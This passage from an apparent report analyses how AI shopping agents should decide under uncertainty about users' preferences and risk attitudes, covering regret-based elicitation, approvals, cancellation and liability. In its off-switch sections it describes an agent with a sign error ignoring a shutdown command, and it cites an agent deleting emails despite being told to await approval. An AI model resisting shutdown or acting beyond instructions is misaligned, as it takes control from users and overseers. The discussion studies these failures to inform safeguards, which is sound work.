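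An agent can use CVaR to compromise between these rules. CVaR equals expected utility when α is 100 percent and the worst case when α is very small. With α at 5 percent, the agent books A only if the probability that the user is time-pressed is below about 0.9 percent, compared with 17 percent under expected utility. An agent that has seen only a few bookings can't estimate such a small probability accurately, so its choice may depend mostly on the prior.

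The worst-case rule also depends on where zero is set on each traveller's utility scale. Suppose the trip itself is worth $100 less to the time-pressed traveller than the table of flights assumes. That traveller's utilities all fall by 100, to −250, −60 and 60. The differences between the flights don't change, so expected utility still favours B and minimax regret still favours C. But B's worst case is now −60, so an agent following the worst-case rule switches to C.

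Minimax regret has a different weakness, which is that adding an option the agent will reject can change its choice among the others. Suppose the airline adds an overnight flight worth 130 to a saver and −200 to a time-pressed traveller. The agent won't book this flight, because its largest regret is 360. But a saver who gets C now misses out on 130, which raises C's largest regret above B's 120, so the agent switches from C to B. Sellers could exploit this, as they could with a pooled fit.

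Maximizing expected utility is usually the best rule for frequent small purchases, where the agent has good probability estimates and losses average out. The more cautious rules make sense when a mistake would cause a large loss and the agent has little basis for its estimates.

### Asking about the options that drive the regret

An agent can also use minimax regret to choose what to ask the user. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) develops this approach for systems that serve many users with different preferences. The system keeps a set of feasible utility functions and finds the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. It then finds the alternative that could cause that regret and asks about a preference that affects which of the two is better. Each answer shrinks the feasible set,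 and the system stops asking when the largest possible regret is acceptable.

Suppose the agent knows only that a user values an hour at between $20 and $70 and airport lounge access at between $0 and $100. A nonstop flight costs $150 more than a one-stop flight and saves three hours, and neither ticket includes a lounge. After the extra fare, the nonstop is worth between $90 less and $60 more to the user than the one-stop. The agent therefore recommends the one-stop, because its largest possible regret is $60, compared with $90 for the nonstop. It also asks whether an hour is worth more than $45 to the user.

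If the user says no, the nonstop is worth at least $15 less than the one-stop, and the largest regret falls to zero. If the user says yes, the agent switches to the nonstop. The user could then lose at most $15, so the agent can probably stop asking.

Boutilier and colleagues call this the "current solution" strategy. They compared it with "halve largest gap", which would have asked about the lounge first because the agent is least certain about that value. "Halve largest gap" has the better theoretical guarantee because it reduces uncertainty evenly across all preferences. But "current solution" worked much better in their experiments because it skips preferences that can't affect the recommendation.

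The approach can handle large catalogues. In *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) tested it on simulated customers choosing a rental car described by 26 attributes, with about 61 billion possible configurations. Most of their strategies reduced the largest possible regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions, and the system took about a second to update its recommendation after each answer. Simple comparisons between a few features were effective for about the first ten questions, but only strategies that also asked about complete cars eliminated the regret.

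Answering 40 questions at 30 seconds each would take a real customer 20 minutes, which might be acceptable for a three-year lease but not for a weekend rental. Many of the questions also asked customers to compare an outcome with a gamble between a better one and a worse one, which people find difficult. Unlike simulated customers, real ones would sometimes answer wrongly. If the agent treats every answer as certain, a single mistake can permanently remove the user's true utility function from the feasible set.

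### Allowing for mistaken answers

*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem by allowing for limited error in the answers. Its motivating example is officials in Los Angeles who allocate scarce housing to homeless people. These officials can choose between two policies but find it hard to state exactly how they weigh efficiency against fairness.

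In the flight example, suppose the agent asks the user to choose between the one-stop and a nonstop that costs $135 more, and the user picks the one-stop. If the agent takes this answer literally, it concludes that the three hours saved are worth at most $135 to the user, or $45 each. If it allows for a mistake of up to $30, it concludes only that they are worth at most $165, or $55 each. At the real price difference of $150, the largest possible regret from booking the one-stop is then $15 instead of zero. This guarantee is weaker, but it still holds if the user's answer was off by up to $30.

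Vayanos and colleagues also choose questions for their effect on the final recommendation. In the version that maximizes the worst case, the system asks the question that achieves

max over questions q, min over answers s, max over options a, min over u in U(q, s) of u(a)

where U(q, s) is the feasible set after the answer. The system assumes that the user will give the least helpful answer and that, of the remaining utility functions, the true one is the worst for whatever it recommends. It then asks the question that leaves it with the best guarantee. Vayanos and colleagues also have a version that minimizes the largest regret, and show that it can lead to different questions. A developer therefore has to choose the decision rule before designing the questions.

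*Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues, 2023) tested the worst-case version on people who do small online tasks for pay. Participants imagined being healthcare professionals in May 2020 who were helping to decide which COVID-19 patients should get a critical care bed. The researchers used UK data to simulate the results of 25 policies and described each policy by 16 features, such as life-years saved and the chances of survival for six age groups. Participants saw 14 of these features, but not the two that measured how unequal the results were across age groups.

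Each participant compared the two policies in each of ten pairs selected by the robust method and ten random pairs. Either set could come first, and participants solved three unrelated puzzles between the sets. The researchers had computed the best next question for each of 29,523 possible sequences of answers in advance, so the survey could display it immediately. The system then recommended one policy based on each set of ten answers, and participants said which recommendation they preferred.

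The researchers recruited 250 people and analysed 193 after removing careless and repeated responses. On average, the robust questions guaranteed a utility of 0.60 and the random ones 0.52. Of the 155 participants who preferred one of the two policies, 94 chose the one based on the robust questions and 61 the other. Johnston and colleagues report this difference of 33 people as a 21 percent improvement. The other 38 participants were indifferent, in some cases because both sets of questions had led to the same policy.

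This is decent evidence that well-chosen questions help real people as well as simulated ones. But both recommendations maximized the worst case, so the experiment doesn't show whether that rule serves people better than maximizing expected utility. Participants also had nothing at stake and spent an average of 6.5 minutes, or less than 20 seconds per comparison, weighing 14 visible features.

Johnston and colleagues argue that participants' preferences were diverse because 128 of the 193 gave a unique sequence of answers to the robust questions. This is weak evidence, since ten two-way choices allow 1,024 sequences. If everyone had clicked at random, about 83 percent of participants would have given a unique sequence. The variety of policies that participants preferred at the end is somewhat better evidence.

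### Offering a short menu

An agent that can't identify the best flight can show the user a few and let them choose. If P(u) is the agent's probability for each utility function, and users always pick their favourite, the expected utility of a menu S is

Σ P(u) × max u(a), where the maximum is over the options a in S.

With 70 percent savers, the possible menus of two compare as follows:

| Menu | Saver gets | Time-pressed traveller gets | Expected utility | Largest regret |
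|---|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | 60 | 40 | 54 | 120 |
| A and B | 100 | 40 | 82 | 120 |
| B and C | 60 | 160 | 90 | 40 |
| A and C | 100 | 160 | 118 | 0 |

The best menu leaves out B, the best single flight, and includes A, the worst. An agent that listed its two highest-scoring flights would show B and C and lose $28 on average. In a larger catalogue, the highest-scoring options are often nearly identical, such as three versions of the same compromise. A good menu contains options that are each the best choice for a different kind of user.

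Showing the user A and C is worth $64 more than booking B. A perfect answer about what kind of traveller the user is would be worth the same amount, because the user's choice from the menu gives the agent the same information. *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) shows that this connection is general. If users choose without error and the agent plans only one question ahead, the best set of options to recommend is also the best set to ask them to choose from. The result holds both for agents that assign probabilities to the user's possible preferences and for agents that minimize the largest regret.

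The connection also suggests a way to build a menu without comparing every possible one. Choosing three flights from 200 gives more than 1.3 million possible menus. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that starts with any menu and works out what each choice would reveal about the user. It then replaces each option with the best one for a user who would have chosen it, and repeats the process until the menu stops changing.

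For example, if the agent starts with a menu of A and B, savers would choose A and travellers short of time would choose B. The best flight for someone who chooses B is C, so the new menu is A and C. When users choose without error, a replacement never makes the menu worse, although the method can end with a menu that is not the best possible. In a large catalogue, the agent can estimate each option's value from a random sample of the utility functions it considers possible.

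But real users make mistakes. If both kinds of user pick the wrong flight 10 percent of the time, the menu's expected utility falls from 118 to about 102. Offering the menu is still better than booking B as long as users choose wrongly less than about 39 percent of the time. The agent can reduce mistakes by labelling the options with their main difference, such as "$100 cheaper, seven hours longer".

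Menus also take up the user's attention. Offering one for every item in a 40-item weekly grocery order would mean 40 menus, so the agent should offer them only for the few items where users' preferences differ most. Each menu can also include "none of these", so that the agent can detect when the user may want something it hasn't considered.

### The user's own attitude to risk

The agent's uncertainty about a user's preferences is separate from the user's own attitude to risk. In the example, a saver who hates risk would still want flight A, because she knows she is a saver. Booking A is risky only from the agent's point of view, since it doesn't know her preferences, so if it books B as a precaution, it is protecting her from a risk she doesn't face.

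When an outcome is uncertain, an agent also needs to know the user's attitude to risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives the example of Nate and Kate, who are choosing a restaurant. Both like a fashionable new place more than twice as much as a mediocre one, and both think they have an even chance of getting a table there. Nate takes the chance, while Kate books the mediocre restaurant. An agent that knew only how much they liked each restaurant would make the same choice for both, which would be wrong for one of them.

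The philosopher Lara Buchak represents this difference with a function r that changes the weight of good outcomes. If an option's possible utilities are u₁, u₂ and so on, from worst to best, its risk-weighted expected utility is

u₁ + Σ r(pᵢ) × (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁), summed from i = 2

where pᵢ is the probability of getting at least uᵢ. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the user gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome.

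Suppose a user has a 0.8 probability of making a tight connection, and the flight is worth 110 to them if they make it and −60 if they miss it. Its expected utility is 76, so a user who is neutral about risk would prefer it to a safe flight worth 70. For a more cautious user with the risk function r(p) = p², its value is −60 + 0.64 × 170 = 48.8, so they would take the safe flight, even though both users agree about how good each outcome is and how likely it is.

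People differ widely in how they feel about risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite experiments by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury in which 56 to 81 percent of participants were averse to risk, 13 to 29 percent were neutral and 6 to 15 percent sought it. An agent could try to measure a user's attitude by offering a series of hypothetical gambles, but Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against this because people are more cautious with real money, and different methods can give different answers about which of two people is more cautious. Ellis and Huang's agent did better with lottery choices, but only when predicting choices between similar lotteries.

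One proposal is for the agent to ask users how willing they are to take risks, on a scale from 0 to 10. In a survey of 22,000 Germans, answers to this question were a fairly reliable guide to people's general attitude to risk. The agent would sort users into five groups and give each group a default. For example, it could plan for users to reach the airport six hours before an international flight if they answer 0 or 1, three hours before if they answer 4 to 6, and one hour before if they answer 9 or 10. The agent would then adjust the default for each area of life. In the German survey, a single general trait explained only about 60 percent of the variation in attitudes across areas such as health, driving and money, so someone who leaves little time to catch a flight may still be careful with savings.

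The right amount of caution also depends on how often the agent will face similar decisions. Many people would refuse a coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and costs $750 on tails. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that many of the same people would accept a hundred such tosses. The average gain is $125 per toss, and the chance of losing money over all hundred is about 7 percent. If a user mainly cares about the yearly total, an agent that makes hundreds of small purchases a year can therefore accept more risk on each one than the user would. But some people dislike the risk itself, and would object to an adviser who gambled with their pension even if the gamble made money.

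### Whose caution a cautious agent expresses

When the agent doesn't know the user's attitude to risk, the developer has to choose a default. Buchak argues that the agent should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude until it learns otherwise. In her example, a driver whose back seat belts are broken needs the passengers' permission to drive without repairing them, but doesn't need permission to repair them and arrive late.

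Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that this default counts the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of depriving them of gains. A client whose adviser invests too cautiously also has grounds for complaint. They illustrate the trade-off with hypothetical portfolios published by the broker Charles Schwab. Between 1970 and 2014, $10,000 would have grown to about $390,000 in the conservative portfolio, with a largest loss of 14 percent, and to $892,000 in the aggressive one, with a largest loss of 44 percent. A developer who assumes that avoiding the loss matters more has chosen a cautious attitude to risk on the user's behalf.

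In the flight example, too, an agent that minimizes the largest regret books C, which costs every saver $100 in regret to protect time-pressed travellers. When 90 percent of users are savers, most people pay for a precaution they don't need. The developer may prefer this because a few furious customers do more damage to its reputation than many slightly disappointed ones. That is a legitimate business concern, but the caution then protects the developer, which shouldn't present it as concern for the individual user.

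Clatterbuck and colleagues think an agent's attitude to risk should depend on its role. An agent that writes emails or negotiates in a user's name represents that person, so it should follow their attitude to risk. For an agent that is more like a tool, they favour letting users choose from a few risk profiles that the developer has tested, excluding reckless ones. A travel company could describe each profile by how often its users missed flights, how long they waited at airports and how much they paid. This seems better than a setting labelled "cautious", because a user can't tell from the label whether the agent will avoid spending money or avoid missing a connection.

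### Utility functions outside the feasible set

All four rules fail if the user's true utility function is missing from the feasible set. An agent using probabilities gives the missing function a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise it. An agent using the worst-case rule or minimax regret calculates a guarantee that doesn't apply to the user.

Suppose the airline also sells a refundable version of flight C for $60 more, and the user is a time-pressed traveller who values a refund option at $200 because a parent is sick. The agent considers only the two original kinds of traveller, neither of whom values refunds. To minimize the largest possible regret, it books the ordinary C, and it calculates that regret can't exceed 100. The actual regret is 140, because the refundable ticket would have been worth 300 to this user and the ordinary one is worth 160. Johnston and colleagues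 acknowledge that their study has the same limit, since policies could have important effects that weren't among the 16 features. They suggest first asking people which features the system should include.

If the agent's feasible set also includes a traveller who values refunds, the agent still books C when it can't ask anything, but it now correctly calculates the largest regret as 140 and finds that it comes from the refundable ticket. An agent using Boutilier and colleagues' strategy would then ask whether the user might have to cancel.

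## Setting limits, approvals and ways to undo a decision

If an agent buys tickets using a preference model that leaves out refunds, it has no reason to ask about them, and it may buy the wrong ticket while calculating that it is being careful. Deployers therefore need protections that still work when the preference model is wrong. They can limit what the agent may do, let the user cancel afterwards, or require the user's approval before it commits to anything.

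### Limits on money and tasks

A spending limit works even if the agent is wrong about what its user wants. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, a consumer guide from November 2026, passes on the advice to give an agent its own bank account with a small balance. The agent then can't spend more than that balance.

But a spending limit doesn't stop the agent from making a cheap choice that suits the user badly. Flight A is the cheapest of the three flights and the worst for a time-pressed traveller. This traveller wants flight C, which a spending limit would rule out first. Small purchases can also add up. An agent with a limit of $100 per purchase can spend $3,000 a month if it buys something every day.

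Task limits restrict the kinds of action an agent can take. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent's provider could turn this request into rules that other companies' systems can enforce: search for 15 minutes, buy nothing, and don't give another agent permission to buy. The user would approve these rules before the agent starts, because the provider could misread the request.

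Software outside the language model has to enforce the limit. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) mentions a security researcher at Meta whose agent deleted emails after she had told it to recommend deletions and wait for her approval. Her instruction was only text for the model to interpret, and nothing else prevented the deletions. Online payments can have the same weakness. Many websites admit an agent that presents an access token, a digital pass that the user may have approved weeks earlier. If the user tells the agent today not to buy, only the agent's provider has that instruction, so a retailer that receives a valid token still completes the sale.

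### How much to delegate

Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, analyse when it is rational to delegate to an agent that is more capable than its user but has somewhat different preferences. They prove that a user should be willing to delegate every possible decision only if she and the agent are almost perfectly aligned. This means that if she learned exactly what the agent believes and values, she would agree with how it ranks any two actions. A single disagreement is enough to rule out delegating every decision, because the agent might have to choose between those two actions.

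Delegating one kind of decision is much easier to justify, because the user only has to compare average results. In one of the paper's examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to be worth −5, 3 or 8 to her. On her own, she always opens it and gets 2.00 on average. Bob has looked inside another box, which lets him rule out one of the three values. If he shared her preferences, he could raise her average to 2.33. But he values an opened box at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, so he sometimes opens a bad box or leaves a good one shut. Her average with Bob is 1.92, so she should decide for herself.

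An agent can also be useful because it has more options, which Herrmann and colleagues call its reach. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same preferences and beliefs, but Bob can find two good boxes that she can't. The average box is worth 0.67 to her if she decides alone and 1.90 if he decides, so she would gain from delegating even if he charged her 1 per box. A travel agent that searches more airlines has a similar advantage, unless the extra options include traps such as an itinerary that changes airports at night.

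Herrmann and colleagues draw the wrong conclusion from one of their examples. A box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225, and Alice, who cares only about the average amount of money, would leave it shut. Bob again rules out one value by looking in another box, and charges a fixed fee of $50. They conclude that Alice should hire him. But his information makes the box worth opening only when it rules out −$400. This happens a quarter of the time, and the box is then worth about $117 on average, so the information is worth at most $29 to her, less than the fee. The paper's scoring rule takes the losses from wrong decisions and subtracts the gains from right ones, so it penalizes a missed gain twice. Comparing expected utilities avoids this.

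The analysis supports giving an agent separate permissions for separate tasks. A user might reasonably let an agent reorder groceries without letting it choose a pension, and a good record with groceries would be weak evidence of how it would handle the pension.

### Bookings that the user can undo

Suppose the agent is 90 percent sure that its user is a saver. If the booking is final, A is worth $75 on average. Now suppose the user can cancel A for $20 and take C instead. A saver keeps A, while a time-pressed traveller switches and ends up with 160 − 20 = $140 instead of −$150. The booking is then worth

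0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 140 = $104

A perfect answer before booking would give $106, so asking adds only $2 when the booking can be cancelled, compared with $31 when it can't. With cancellation, savers, who are nine in ten users, also don't have to answer a question.

The $104 value of the cancellable booking depends on users noticing the mistake in time. If half of the time-pressed travellers don't, the booking is worth $89.50, and a perfect answer beforehand is worth $16.50. The most the agent should pay for the right to cancel A then falls from $29 to $14.50. C also has to remain available. If everyone notices the mistake but C's fare rises by $50 before they cancel, the booking is worth $99.

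Being able to cancel a flight can change which one the agent should book, much as corrections did for REVOIR. The table shows the average value of each flight when the user has a 0.7 probability of being a "saver", any flight costs $20 to cancel, and both kinds of user are equally likely to notice a mistake.

| Flight booked | Booking is final | Half of users notice | All users notice |
|---|---|---|---|
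| A | $25 | $68.50 | $112 |
| B | $54 | $76 | $98 |
| C | $48 | $76 | $104 |

The compromise, B, is best if fewer than half of users notice. C is best if 50 to 74 percent notice, and A is best if more do. If a developer assumed that everyone reads the confirmation email, the agent would book A, the riskiest flight, even for people who don't read it.

An agent can also infer too much when a user doesn't cancel. If half of the time-pressed travellers miss the mistake, silence after booking A should raise the probability of "saver" from 0.9 to about 0.95. An agent that assumes everyone would have noticed raises it to 1 and permanently rules out the other possibility. The confirmation should therefore state the cancellation deadline and the fact most likely to change the user's mind, such as the seven-hour layover.

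Some actions can't be fully undone. If, during a negotiation, an agent reveals the highest price its user would pay, the user can cancel the deal, but the seller will still know that price. The user has to be able to stop the agent before it takes actions like this.

### Why an uncertain agent would wait for approval

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows why an agent that is unsure what its user wants can gain by letting the user stop it. The paper is about advanced AI in general. A system with a fixed goal, by contrast, has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal once it is turned off.

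In the game, an agent can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the user to allow or stop it. The action is worth U to the user, and stopping is worth 0. The user knows U, but the agent has only probabilities for it. If the agent waits, a rational user allows the action only when U is positive. The agent's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is the smaller of two numbers:

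min { P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] }

The first number is the benefit the user would lose if the agent switched itself off, and the second is the harm the user would suffer if it always acted. Neither can be negative, so waiting never makes the result worse. If the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad, waiting is strictly better.

If the agent assigns a 0.9 probability to the user being a saver, booking flight A immediately is worth $75. If it waits for approval, savers approve and time-pressed travellers refuse, so waiting is worth 0.9 × $100 = $90, a gain of $15. At a probability of 0.7, the gain is $45. An agent that is certain the user is a saver gains nothing by waiting, because it doesn't expect the user to refuse.

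Users also make mistakes. Suppose both kinds of user give the wrong response with probability ε. If the agent is 90 percent sure, the gain from waiting becomes 15 − 105ε, which is negative if users are wrong more than one time in seven. If the agent is 99 percent sure, it should act without waiting if users are wrong more than about 1.5 percent of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that an agent should sometimes refuse to defer to its user, as when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool. But adult shoppers are better able to make their own decisions, and an agent that could decide when its user is too careless to consult would have a lot of power over that person's money. Developers can avoid this by making user approval a fixed rule, as OpenAI and Meta currently do for purchases.

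In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty about the user's preferences matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less able to choose an action worth proposing, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem of a wrong or incomplete preference model by making the agent as uncertain as possible.

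*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why an agent might not defer to the user. It might not value learning, or it might doubt that the user's response would reveal what the user prefers. The second doubt is reasonable if the user can't tell what they are approving.

### When the user and the agent know different things

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, illustrate this with an agent that deletes files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether its code is the old or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

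| User's system | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always asks, the user can't tell whether the code she is approving is old or modern. She should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and approve on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, for an average result of 1. If the agent instead runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75, because the user can infer from a request that the code is modern. A perfectly rational user would therefore want this agent to sometimes act without asking her.

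An agent that tells the user everything it knows can leave the whole decision to her, but partial improvements can backfire. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the user more information, or the agent less, sometimes means the agent does best by deferring to her less. Communication limited to short messages can have the same effect.

Suppose an agent asks a traveller to approve a nonrefundable ticket. She knows that her parent is sick and that she may have to cancel, but the agent doesn't have this information. If the approval screen shows only the flight, the total and the card, she can't tell that she would lose the fare. The screen should also show the cancellation terms and at least one rejected flight that differs in an important way.

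### When users click through

Asking for approval adds nothing if the user approves everything. In the flight example, it is worth $15 if every time-pressed traveller spots the problem, $7.50 if half do and nothing if none do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the user's response is unrelated to the action's value, waiting for it is never better than the best the agent could do alone. This result applies to users who click "approve" without reading.

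Requiring approval for more purchases can make each approval less useful, because someone who carefully reads one request a week may skim forty. Genasci Smith and colleagues propose mandatory consent only for high-stakes actions and sensitive areas such as finance, since asking about everything would defeat the purpose of having an agent. The flight example suggests also prioritizing approval for actions that the user can't undo. If cancelling costs $20 and users always notice mistakes, asking first is worth at most $2, which is less than some users would pay to avoid the interruption.

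Users who miss a problem when they approve a purchase may also miss the chance to cancel it. Suppose half of the time-pressed travellers approve A without noticing the layover, and the rest reject it and get C. If half of those who approved A notice the layover in time to cancel, the arrangement with both approval and cancellation is worth $97.75. If they all ignore the confirmation email too, it is worth $90.50, and the right to cancel adds nothing. A developer can test for this by counting how many users who cancelled had approved the purchase within a few seconds.

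### Agents that are confidently wrong

The argument for deferring assumes that the agent's probabilities are reasonable. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that people want an off switch mainly for cases where the designers have made a mistake. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the approach behind the off-switch game, an agent tries to satisfy preferences that it has to learn from a person.

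In Carey's example, an agent has a 10 percent chance of containing a sign error that makes it value an outcome at 54 when it is worth −50. The error matters half the time, so the bad outcome has a 5 percent chance of happening and lowers the average result by 2.5. Nothing else in the game is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the person does. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty agent is sure that continuing is better and ignores the command.

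The average becomes positive, at 0.9, if designers build the agent to always obey the shutdown command, but it turns negative again if the agent can avoid the situations in which the command works. Rewarding the agent for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. Carey concludes that designers should put shutdown in a small, separate module that they can check thoroughly, and that the agent should have no reason to avoid it. A payment system that blocks payments above a spending limit is a modest example, since it works even if every number in the preference model is wrong.

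### Following orders or inferred preferences

An agent with a wrong model might also disregard direct orders. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compare an agent that always obeys with one that learns from its user's orders and then does what it thinks the user would prefer. They measure the difference as

autonomy advantage = E[utility of the agent's action − utility of the ordered action]

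If the user never makes mistakes, the best agent always obeys. If the user sometimes makes mistakes, an agent with a correct model and the best estimate of the user's preferences does at least as well as an obedient one in every round, and eventually does better. For example, an agent that knows a user has always chosen morning flights can catch the mistake if she accidentally orders one at 9 p.m. instead of 9 a.m. The more mistakes users make, the more the agent can eventually gain by correcting them, but it also learns more slowly because their orders are less reliable evidence of what they prefer.

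These results reverse when the model leaves out features that the user cares about. In the simulations, users had ten actions to choose from and cared about ten features. An agent missing some of these features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. An agent with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to but still outperformed the obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

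Suppose the traveller with the sick parent directly orders the agent to buy the refundable version of flight C. The agent's model gives refunds no value, so the agent can only explain the order as a mistake. If it acts on the preferences it inferred instead of the order, it buys the ordinary ticket, and the regret is again $140.

Milli and colleagues propose a check for missing features:

1. The agent obeys every order for a trial period.
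2. For each order, it finds the preferences that would make that order most likely, ignoring all its other evidence.
3. It checks whether it would have followed the order if it had acted on those preferences.
4. If it would have disobeyed more than a small share of the orders, it keeps obeying after the trial. Otherwise it starts acting on inferred preferences.

The check works because, if the model contains the right features, some set of preferences can explain almost any single order. An agent that often can't find such a set is probably missing a feature. With a trial of ten orders, the agent with the check did better than the unchecked one when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

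The check can miss errors in how the agent records the user's actions. Carey imagines an agent that records two actions as the same one. It appears to predict the user perfectly during the trial and then always performs the worse action. A travel-booking agent that stores only the route, date and time of past bookings could make this mistake. If the user always bought refundable tickets, the agent would appear to predict each booking correctly, pass the check and start buying nonrefundable ones.

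A shopping agent can also check with the user before it obeys or overrides an order, for example by saying, "This ticket costs $60 more because it's refundable. Is that what you want?" The user can then correct a mistake or confirm the choice, perhaps because a parent is sick and they might have to cancel. If the user doesn't reply, following the order is usually safer, because the order is direct evidence of what the user wants, while the agent has only inferred that it might be a mistake.

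### Who pays for an unwanted purchase

If a user disputes an agent's purchase, the bank will check whether the user authorized it. According to Kiplinger, banks treat an agent like someone who has borrowed the user's credit card. They consider even a wrong purchase authorized, so the user usually has to pay. Kiplinger reports that American Express is the only card provider that protects users against incorrect purchases by AI agents.

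Even a clear violation of the user's instructions can be hard to prove. Suppose a user tells an agent to find a shirt but not buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. In Fortune's description of such a dispute, the retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records can be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task.

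Google's Agent Payments Protocol is meant to improve this evidence. According to Fortune, its records can show what information each participant in a disputed transaction received. The article argues that a complete system would also link the user's account, the agent and the specific task in a digitally signed record, check the task's limits before each action, and make later changes to the records detectable. Such records could establish that the shirt purchase exceeded the agent's authority, but not who has to refund the money.

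The AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate on July 21, 2026, would give users the right to have registered agents act for them on large online platforms, and would require agents to keep records. The bill was before the Senate Commerce Committee when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analysed it that month. The June draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) requires the user's authorization to be documented, limited in scope and revocable, and the agent to record its actions in real time. Users could see these records on request, and providers couldn't use their terms of service to remove the agent's duties.

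The draft also forbids an agent from acting against the "directions or reasonable expectations of the user". This comes closer to covering a preference error than a rule about authorization does, because a user may reasonably expect a ticket to be refundable without having said so. But the draft holds the provider responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations, so a single bad booking might not count. Davis Wright Tremaine also notes that the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss if it acts without authority. The firm's example is a request to "book a good hotel in New York" that produces a much more expensive booking than the user expected.

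British guidance is clearer about responsibility but covers a different relationship, the one between a business and its customers. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) says businesses are responsible for an AI agent's conduct towards customers just as they are for an employee's, even if another company built the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

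The guidance mainly concerns agents that businesses use to serve their customers, and it doesn't cover when a shopper's own agent can commit the shopper to a purchase. But one of its examples is a comparison service whose agent asks customers for their preferences and recommends deals. The results should match what the customer asked for, and the service should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks results and any links with suppliers. If the agent keeps recommending deals that don't match, the business should fix the agent quickly. A company that sells a personal shopping agent also has customers, so it would be wise to meet the same standard.

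None of these records can prove that the user wanted what the agent bought. Suppose a traveller in a hurry asks for a cheap flight, approves flight A without noticing the layover and pays with her own card. The records would correctly show that she authorized the agent, that it followed her instructions and that she approved the total, even though she got the wrong flight. A record of the alternatives on her screen would be more useful to the developer, because it would show whether she rejected flight C or never saw it.

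### A duty of loyalty

Genasci Smith and colleagues propose that the companies behind consumer agents should owe their users a duty of loyalty, like the one a lawyer owes a client. The duty would fall on the companies because software is not a legal person and has no assets to pay compensation with. Companies would have to ask for consent before high-stakes actions, disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, avoid steering users towards their own products or partners against the users' interests, and use the data they collect only for the user's task unless the user agrees otherwise. The duty would apply first in sectors such as healthcare and finance.

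They argue that disclosure alone is too weak, because a user can't judge a conflict of interest without seeing the options the agent rejected. An AI travel agent could disclose that it earns commissions and still book an expensive partner hotel without mentioning a cheaper one with better reviews. Lawsuits would rarely expose such steering, since each user loses little and may never find out.

The duty would do less to prevent honest mistakes. A company with no conflict of interest could still run an agent that books A for a time-pressed traveller. Genasci Smith and colleagues also want companies to report serious incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. These include unauthorized actions, financial damage and major, harmful departures from users' instructions. Buying the shirt against instructions might qualify. The traveller's booking probably wouldn't,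 because she approved it, and the company might learn of the mistake only if she complained.

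## Testing whether the agent serves different users well

A company that waits for users to complain will miss many of its agent's mistakes. It has to look for them, and the mistakes it finds will depend on what it measures.

### What to measure

Suppose 90 percent of users are savers, and an evaluator compares three agents that each book the same flight for everyone.

| Flight for everyone | Mean regret | Median regret | Mean regret of the worst-off tenth |
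|---|---|---|---|
| A | $31 | $0 | $310 |
| B | $48 | $40 | $120 |
| C | $90 | $100 | $100 |

The mean and the median both favour A, even though it serves the time-pressed tenth of users badly. The standard deviation of regret, $93 for A and $24 for B, shows that regret varies more under A, but not which users lose. An evaluator should report the regret of the worst-off tenth beside the mean and find out what those users have in common.

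Evaluators should add up each user's regret before looking at the worst tenth of users. If everyone takes ten trips and the same tenth of users get the wrong flight every time, each of them loses $3,100. If every user gets one wrong flight, each loses $310, but the worst tenth of bookings looks the same as in the first case.

When the measurements are noisy, picking out the worst-off users also exaggerates their losses, for the same reason as the optimizer's curse. With a typical error of $40 per user, the worst tenth would appear to lose $70 more than average even if everyone did equally well. An evaluator can avoid this by using half of each user's bookings to identify the worst-off users and the other half to measure their regret.

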